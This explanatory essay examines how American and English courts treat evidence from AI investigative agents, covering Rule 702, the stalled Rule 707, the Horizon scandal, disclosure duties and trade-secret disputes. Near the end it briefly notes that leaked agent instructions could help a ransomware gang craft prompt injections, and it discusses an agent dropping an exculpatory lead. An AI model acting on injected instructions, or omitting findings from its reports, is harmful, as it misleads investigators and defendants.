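Federal judges decide whether to admit expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable methods, and the expert applied them reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested asking whether anyone has tested and published the method, how often it errs, what standards govern it, and whether specialists accept it. Some state courts mainly ask whether specialists accept the method.

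If the analyst decodes the control server's address herself, she can explain the method to the jury and show them the result, so it hardly matters that an agent found the address first. If she testifies instead that the agent attributed the attack to a particular group, a judge should ask how often it gets such attributions wrong. Language models have often named the wrong group in tests, and a defence lawyer could use those results to challenge the attribution.

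She would also have to appear in person. After *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), prosecutors can't instead have a colleague repeat her written conclusions as the basis for his own. The defence has no right to question the agent, because courts have generally held that the right to confront witnesses covers people's statements, not a machine's output.

Prosecutors might try to avoid Rule 702 by calling no expert at all. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Jesse Furman, the judge who chairs the federal committee, writes that a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system could present its match without knowing how the system works, and Rule 702 wouldn't clearly apply. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks the existing rules mostly work for AI evidence when a real expert testifies. But in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence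 Law’s AI Problem* (2026), he writes that no evidence rule directly bars a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

### The stalled Rule 707

The committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. It would apply the standards of Rule 702 to a machine's conclusion when a party offers it without an expert. The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

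The department later sent a 13-page letter predicting "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation" and arguing that existing rules already cover such evidence, Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported. The department has an interest in keeping the requirements light because it includes the FBI, but other critics raised practical objections. A trial lawyers' association feared that the draft would apply to location data and security camera footage, which courts routinely admit.

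It is also unclear how often the problem arises. One submission in the hearing papers from U.S. Courts (2026) reported no case, as of January 2026, in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert was already a problem, especially in criminal cases, but they were describing AI of all kinds, including facial recognition. Most American defendants plead guilty, and evidence that nobody challenges seldom produces a published ruling.

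In May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to publish it again yet. The new version covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence. It would normally require an expert, except in unusual cases where other proof, such as validation tests, shows the system is reliable. The side using the evidence would also have to notify its opponent in advance.

The draft's accompanying note would fit agents well. Under it, judges should consider what records a system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators have access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, unless validation studies show a low error rate.

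Experts who spoke to the committee in Boston on 15 October struggled to separate AI from ordinary software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). By November the judiciary was "inching toward mothballing" its AI evidence project, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Even if the judiciary revives Rule 707, the rule couldn't take effect for years. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date more than three years away.

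### Britain's presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly. If the defence produces evidence to the contrary, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable, according to Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*. The threshold for a challenge is low in principle, but the organisation that runs the computer often holds the evidence of a fault.

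The Post Office cases showed how badly the presumption that computers are operating correctly can go wrong. From 1999 the Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran or worked in its branches, because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, explains that the Post Office relied on the presumption in those prosecutions. A postmaster could see that the figures were wrong but had no access to the central records that might have explained why.

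In December 2019 a High Court judge found that errors in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, could have caused shortfalls like those blamed on subpostmasters. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose its problems. The legal presumption that computers work correctly had made it hard for defendants to challenge Horizon, and the disclosure failures deprived them of the evidence they needed to do so.

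Until 2000, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that the system was working properly, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. The Ministry of Justice has warned that requiring proof for every device could slow cases down. It asked for views in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*.

To address the concern about delay, the academic project PROBabLE Futures (2025) suggested three levels of scrutiny. Complex systems that work with probabilities would face the most scrutiny, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules would face the least. The prosecution would have to establish reliability. An agent would belong in the highest level, while an approved breath-testing device would need much less proof.

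In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed abolishing the presumption but withdrew her amendment after discussions with the minister. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's impression that the minister would rather deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules. He also relayed the minister's comparison with Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. The presumption still applies, and any reform depends on the new rules and on prosecution guidance.

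The presumption that a computer was working properly doesn't suit agents. A log server that records the wrong time is faulty, but an agent can run exactly as its developer intended and still attribute an offence to the wrong person. Proof that the software was working therefore wouldn't show that its answer was right. An English judge should treat an agent's attribution as expert opinion and ask for a reliable basis for it.

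### Finding what helps the defence

*Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires American prosecutors to give the defence favourable evidence if it could affect the outcome. *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) made them responsible for finding out what the police know. Federal rules also let defendants inspect the results of scientific tests and documents that matter to their defence.

Suppose the lead that the agent dropped in round 13 was a sign-in linking the former technician to the hospital attack. If prosecutors charge the student, they probably have to disclose the sign-in even if no officer ever opened the log, because the FBI has the record. But a court might decide that police don't "know" about a record in their software that no officer has read.

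The student would be worse off if the FBI had deleted the log. Under *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), when police lose evidence that might have helped a defendant, they violate his constitutional rights only if they acted in bad faith. An agency that automatically deletes logs after 90 days could escape any penalty, unless another law or a court order required it to keep them. Careful agencies therefore have little incentive to keep records that may embarrass them.

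In England and Wales, prosecutors must disclose material that might reasonably undermine their case or help the defence. Police must also follow reasonable lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect. Officers currently process and summarise potentially relevant files by hand. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* reports that the average fraud case has more than 4 million documents, which would take one officer about 37 years to review at a minute each.

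In July 2026 the government accepted the barrister Jonathan Fisher's recommendation to legislate so that AI can review this material. Software could help with the volume, but it may miss documents whose importance depends on the rest of the case. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that a search for "fraud" or "fake" won't find an innocuous-looking email that clears somebody, and that some past failures happened because people had the material but didn't recognise its significance.

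Suppose that 200 of the 4 million documents help the defence and the AI finds 95 per cent of them, missing ten. If an officer reads 10,000 of the remaining documents at random, the chance of finding at least one of those ten is about 2.5 per cent. The defence should therefore see the instructions given to the software and be able to request its own searches. A defence lawyer who knows that the student sat an exam on the day of the ransom payment can ask for documents that no general search would pick out.

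### The first laws and rulings

Some American states have begun to regulate AI-written police reports. California's SB 524, signed in October 2025, requires officers to disclose when AI wrote any part of an official report and to sign that they have checked it. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, and record who used the software and which video or audio it drew on. Utah passed a shorter law in 2025 that also requires disclosure and a check for accuracy.

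California's law would let the defence see whether an officer deleted a word like "possibly" from an AI draft. But it doesn't require the agency to keep a record of every search an agent runs and every result, which is needed to check the agent's findings. The law also covers California's police but not the FBI.

The few relevant rulings concern other kinds of software. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a judge in Washington state refused to admit a phone video that the defence had enhanced with AI, partly because forensic video specialists hadn't accepted the method. The closest comparison to an investigative agent may be Cybercheck, a program whose Canadian maker claimed it could use public internet data to place suspects near crime scenes. In 2023 an Ohio judge excluded its analysis after its creator refused to disclose the method, and a New York judge excluded it because prosecutors hadn't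 shown that it was reliable. These trial court rulings don't bind other courts, but a police unit that can't explain its agent could expect similar objections.

### Secret methods and the right to test them

The defence's best argument is that outsiders find errors that developers miss or don't disclose. The Post Office had a strong interest in believing Horizon was reliable, and defendants had no practical way to examine it. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the source code of a DNA analysis program under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. A California appeals court had refused access to the same program's code in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015) because it was a trade secret.

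Police worry most about losing a method for good. If a ransomware gang learned how an agent recognises its servers, the gang could change those servers within a day, and knowing the agent's exact instructions would help it write a better prompt injection. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that many forensic tool vendors don't want to reveal methods that took years and a lot of money to build. Vendors can also argue that testing a program on known cases reveals its error rate without anyone reading its code.

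In 2017 prosecutors dropped a case rather than disclose the code the FBI had used to hack visitors to the Playpen site. The defendant, Jay Michaud, had asked to see the code. In 2016 a federal judge in Washington state accepted that the FBI had good reasons to keep part of it secret, but excluded the evidence the code had produced. Other judges refused similar requests from Playpen defendants because they doubted that the code would help the defence.

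The vendors' argument about testing is stronger for agents than it was for DNA software. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and an expert can't read them to find out why it misread a time zone. She would learn more from the complete record and from running the agent herself. A judge could let her test the agent at an FBI office, under an order not to publish its instructions. She could give the agent the hospital's logs and copies with different time zones, and count how often it named the wrong customer.

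If the FBI or the vendor refused even that, prosecutors would have to leave the agent's attribution out of the trial. They could still call a witness from the exchange to authenticate its records and the analyst to explain her own decoding.
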